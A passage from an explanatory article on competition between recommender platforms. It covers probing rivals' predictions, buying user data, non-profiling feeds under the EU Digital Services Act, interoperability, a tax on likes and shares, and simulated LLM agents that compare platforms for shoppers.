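In the earlier example, the correct prediction is $x_1 + 10x_2$, and Alder has learned only the first weight because all its users have the features $(1, 0)$. If Alder learns from Birch's prediction of 10 for people with the features $(0, 1)$, its second weight rises from 0 to 10. Alder can then serve everybody without making its predictions worse for its own users.

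Probing is less attractive when users need different models. In the market from the proof of the trap theorem, the 1% of users on Alder need a slope of 9, and the 99% on Birch need a slope of −1. If Alder probes Birch about the 99% with $p$ at 1, Alder's slope falls to about −0.8. Its full-population risk drops from 99 to about 1, but its own users' loss rises from 0 to 96. The 99% gain nothing, because Birch already served them perfectly. Even with $p$ at 0.01, Alder's users have a loss of about 25. Narang and colleagues suggest a small $p$ for a platform that prioritizes its existing users.

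The stored answers are useful only if they are accurate. Narang and colleagues describe four situations in which a platform can get accurate answers. In the table, $B$ is an upper bound on the average squared error of the answers, and $\varepsilon$ is the full-population risk of the best single model.

| What the platform knows | Whom it asks | What must be true of the rivals | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
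| Nothing about its rivals | Every platform | More than half have models close to the best single model | $R^2r^2 + 2\varepsilon$ |
| Which rival is the market leader | The leader | The leader's full-population risk is at most $\xi$ | $\xi$ |
| A promising group of rivals | That group | More than half of the group have models close to the best single model | $R^2r^2 + 2\varepsilon$ |
| Which platform each user prefers | That user's favourite | Each fits its own users as well as it can | $\varepsilon$ |

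Here $r$ is the greatest distance between a "close" model's parameters and the best ones, and $R$ is the greatest length of a user's feature vector. The median protects the platform from bad answers as long as most answers are good. If five rivals predict 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 9 and −4, the median is 3.1. In the last situation, every rival can make terrible predictions for the general population, because the platform asks each rival only about the people that rival knows.

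For squared error, and with probability at least $1-\kappa$, the full-population risk of a platform that probes is at most a constant times

$$\frac{p+1}{p}\,\varepsilon + B + \lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 + \frac{(p+1)\,C}{p\,\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\kappa)}{n}}$$

The first term is the error that even the best single model makes, multiplied by a factor that grows as the platform gives probing less weight, from 2 when $p$ is 1 to 11 when $p$ is 0.1. The second term is the error in the rivals' answers. The third comes from a penalty, $\lambda$, that keeps the model's parameters small and so pulls them away from the best ones, $\theta^*$. The last term is the error from asking only $n$ questions, where $C$ depends on the scale of the data and the models. Quadrupling the number of questions halves this term. A larger $\lambda$ also reduces it, but increases the third term.

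Narang and colleagues tested probing with the same simulated loyalties as in their earlier experiments. One learner probed each user's favourite platform, while the others trained as usual. On the census task, the prober's accuracy on the whole population rose from about 60% to 78%, roughly one percentage point below that of a model trained on everyone's data. On MovieLens, the prober's average squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. Probing still helped when the learner sent a moderate share of its questions to the wrong platform.

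It also needed few questions. Accuracy on the census task was about 68% with five questions and 78% with 50. But that model has only 16 features, so a commercial recommender would probably need far more questions. The proofs cover only linear models with convex losses, although small neural networks gave similar results on the census data.

The stored answers become outdated as tastes and rivals change. Asking again would update them, but if several platforms kept learning from one another, they might train on each other's mistakes. Narang and colleagues leave this problem open.

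Getting a rival's predictions may be harder still. A feed shows which clips the rival chose, but not what it predicted for the others. To find out what TikTok would show a pensioner, a competitor would have to run an account that behaves like one, as auditors do. Companies can also forbid rivals from learning from their outputs. Language-model developers already train on one another's outputs, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' outputs to build a competing model.

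### Buying data can make the choices alike

A platform could also pay outsiders for their data. *Competition over data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022) adds this option to Ginart and colleagues' model of competing predictors. In its simulations, 18 predictors start with 50 to 200 examples each and compete for 10,000 users. When a predictor's prediction for a user is uncertain, it can offer to buy her data, for instance with a discount, and she accepts one offer at random. If she gets no offers, she is more likely to pick a predictor whose prediction is correct.

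On a dataset of hand postures, giving each predictor a budget of 400 purchases raised the predictors' average accuracy from 40.5% to 46.4%. But the accuracy of the predictions users picked mostly fell, for example from 87.5% to 81.4% on insurance data. The researchers measured accuracy with purchases switched off, so the drop isn't explained by discounts that tempted people to accept worse predictions.

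Better data can leave users worse off if it makes competing apps' predictions more alike. Suppose two apps are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Both are right in 64% of cases, and only one is right in 32%. If users pick the right app in nine out of ten cases where only one is right, they get a correct prediction 92.8% of the time. Now suppose both apps buy the same kind of data and improve to 85%, but make identical errors. Users then get a correct prediction only 85% of the time.

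The size of the effect in the simulations partly reflects an assumption about users. Kwon and colleagues gave 30% of them a random correct answer to represent unpredictable choices. With two possible answers, no single predictor could then be right more than 85% of the time. The 87.5% on the insurance data was possible only because the predictors' guesses differed, which gave users several chances to find a match. The assumption is reasonable if people's choices are that unpredictable, but otherwise it exaggerates the value of variety.

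The same problem could affect probing if many platforms copied one market leader. Their full-population risk would fall, but users would have less to choose from. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, pooling data has another drawback because it discourages exploration.

### Feeds without profiling

Regulators have so far concentrated on what users can switch off. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. According to iSchools, an association of university information schools, this version is typically a chronological feed, and users often tire of it and go back to the default.

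Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024) use a model in *Feed for Good?* to explain why this remedy is too weak. Users in the model enjoy posts that agree with them, but also want to learn the truth about a question, such as whether a vaccine works. How long they scroll depends only on enjoyment, so a platform that maximises scrolling shows each user posts from the people most like her. On a very large platform, these people are almost identical to her, so she learns almost nothing from them.

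Suppose residents of the town estimate how many minutes the bypass would save them, and each estimate has an average squared error of 1. A resident who reads ten near-copies of her own estimate still has an error of 1. If she instead reads a chronological feed and averages ten posts from residents whose errors are unrelated, her error falls to 0.1. But the average squared difference between her estimate and the posts she reads rises from about 0 to 2. She gains 0.9 in accuracy and loses 2 in agreement, so she prefers the chronological feed only if accuracy matters to her more than 2.2 times as much as agreement.

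Risco and Lleonart-Anguix also consider putting one person with opposite views at the top of each personalised feed. Suppose the bypass would save ten minutes and a resident expects 14. Her exact opposite expects six, so the average of the two is correct. They conclude that on a very large platform this does not reduce the user's agreement with her feed. That is hard to accept, because the two estimates are eight minutes apart and such differences reduce enjoyment in their own model. They concede that people might ignore their opposites.

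Even people who stay with a chronological feed may be affected by their old algorithmic one, because they still follow accounts that the algorithm promoted, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

### Changing feeds without losing friends

Risco and Lleonart-Anguix prefer horizontal interoperability, in which competing services exchange posts as email providers exchange messages. A resident on Alder would see posts by her friends on Birch, but Alder's algorithm would rank them. Her friends would no longer be a reason to choose Birch. Platforms could then compete only on their algorithms, so a company that ranked for engagement at its users' expense would lose those users to one that ranked posts in their interest.

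They argue this informally, without a proof. The argument holds only if people can recognise which feed is better for them, which the naive users in Banchio and colleagues' model can't do. The established platform's algorithm would also keep its data advantage, because a new platform would receive the posts of a user's friends but not the years of clicks the established platform uses to work out which of those posts she likes.

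Interoperability might worsen overspecialisation. People who can reach everyone from one app have less reason to use a second, so each platform would receive data on fewer people. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix cite research on messaging services according to which less multi-homing could harm competition, but they expect social media to work differently because platforms would still compete on algorithms. Finally, people who enjoy agreement may choose a one-sided feed even when every platform serves them faithfully.

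A more radical proposal, vertical interoperability, would separate ranking from the platform. Alder would have to give independent companies access to its posts and friendship network, and residents could choose one of those companies to rank their feeds. Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the digital-rights group Panoptykon argues for this in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (Szymielewicz, 2026). Residents could escape Alder's ranking without leaving the platform, and the platform's incentives would matter less.

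Europe had not adopted either kind of interoperability for social networks when Szymielewicz described the rules in February 2026. The Digital Markets Act required interoperability for the largest messaging services, and a review due that year had to consider extending the requirement to social networks. Szymielewicz expected a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act by the end of 2026 and a revision of the Digital Services Act in 2027. Most large platforms had introduced a feed that didn't use profiling, but according to Szymielewicz they had made it hard to find or didn't remember the user's choice.

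Szymielewicz acknowledges that nobody will know which approach works until someone tries. The closest evidence comes from Stray and colleagues, whose browser extension reordered people's feeds from outside the platform, as an independent ranking company would. Their alternatives slightly reduced affective polarisation but also made people's experiences slightly worse, so users might not have chosen them freely. Supporters of the bypass could also choose a ranking service run by the campaign for the road, which could make their feeds more one-sided than before even though everyone would still be on the same platform. An independent company that depended on advertising would also have the same reason as Alder to pursue engagement.

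### A tax on likes and shares

If the ranking objective causes the harm, changing who ranks the feed addresses it only indirectly. Germano and colleagues propose taxing the platform for each highlight, meaning a like or share. The tax would make highlights less profitable, so the platform should lower $\eta$, the extra weight it gives them in its ranking. The government could levy the tax by counting likes and shares, without judging any content or dictating an algorithm.

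Germano and colleagues derive this from their model and haven't tested it. They expect a higher tax to lower $\eta$ steadily, but the basic model implies something more abrupt. Each of its $N$ users clicks on exactly one item, so the number of clicks never changes. If clicks and highlights are worth the same to the platform, $H(\eta)$ is the number of highlights and $c$ is the tax on each, the platform earns

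$$N + (1-c)\,H(\eta)$$

Suppose 1,000 people produce 200 highlights when $\eta$ is 0 and 300 when it is 10. With a tax of 0.5, the platform earns 1,100 when $\eta$ is 0 and 1,150 when it is 10, so it still chooses 10. With a tax of 1.5, it earns 900 and 850, so it chooses 0. A tax below 1 has no effect on the ranking, and one above 1 removes the extra weight entirely. The response could be more gradual on a real platform, where the ranking also affects how much people click.

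The right tax also depends on the subject. Moderates seem to share content such as sport and entertainment as readily as extremists do. For this content, giving highlights more weight brings people's clicks closer to the truth, so Germano and colleagues find no need for a tax. They suggest taxing only political or health posts, for instance, but the government would then have to classify posts, which a uniform tax avoids. A platform might also respond by making feeds more personalised, which would widen the gap between the two sides again.

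### Agents that compare platforms

People could get some of the benefits of open feeds without new laws if software agents consulted several platforms for them. Two teams with mostly the same members, from Tsinghua University and Tencent, simulated such agents in 2026. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to play shoppers, agents and platforms. Each shopper's request was based on a product that a real Amazon customer had rated highly. Six platforms each offered one product with an explanation, and the agent gave the shopper a shortlist of three.

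The highly rated product reached the agent in nearly nine out of ten cases. Shoppers who had to pick one platform at random encountered it in about one in five. They also bought it more than four times as often with the agent. But the simulation's rules largely determined this result. Each platform had a 25% chance of stocking the product, and if it did, the program forced the product into its offers 80% of the time. A randomly chosen platform therefore had a 20% chance of offering it. Because at least one of the six platforms always stocked the product, the same rule gives about an 87% chance that at least one would offer it. Real shoppers also wouldn't choose at random, since they have some idea which shop sells guitars.

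The other findings depend less on this rule. When Hong and colleagues increased the number of platforms from 6 to 24, the product reached the agent 8 percentage points more often, but shoppers bought it 13 points less often because more products were competing for the same three places. Platforms that exaggerated made up a third of the market but took 73–78% of the top places on the shortlists. That share fell to 36–41% when agents kept records of whether each platform's earlier claims had proved true.

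Zheng and colleagues followed their users for much longer. In an artificial market with 16 platforms, the average user was worse off after the first 64 recommendations. After 4,096, which would take more than a year at ten a day, average utility was 0.048 higher than on the user's original platform, on a scale from 0 to 1, though about a third of users were still worse off. The small shortfall in the market built on Amazon data was too close to zero to establish a loss. It became a gain when the researchers estimated satisfaction from past ratings instead of from how closely a product matched the user's interests.

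An agent of this kind uses several platforms on its user's behalf (multi-homing). A platform would receive requests from people who never open its app, which could weaken the overspecialisation trap, but it would learn how they respond only when the agent chose its items. Neither simulation tested this, because the platforms didn't retrain their recommenders, and neither measured opinions. If an agent learned that a resident likes clips in favour of the bypass, it might collect them from every platform in town and so build an echo chamber, even if no single platform had created one.

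OpenAI already offers personal agent features to paying ChatGPT subscribers. The simulated agents had nothing of their own to sell, but a company such as Meta could profit from an agent that favoured its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram.
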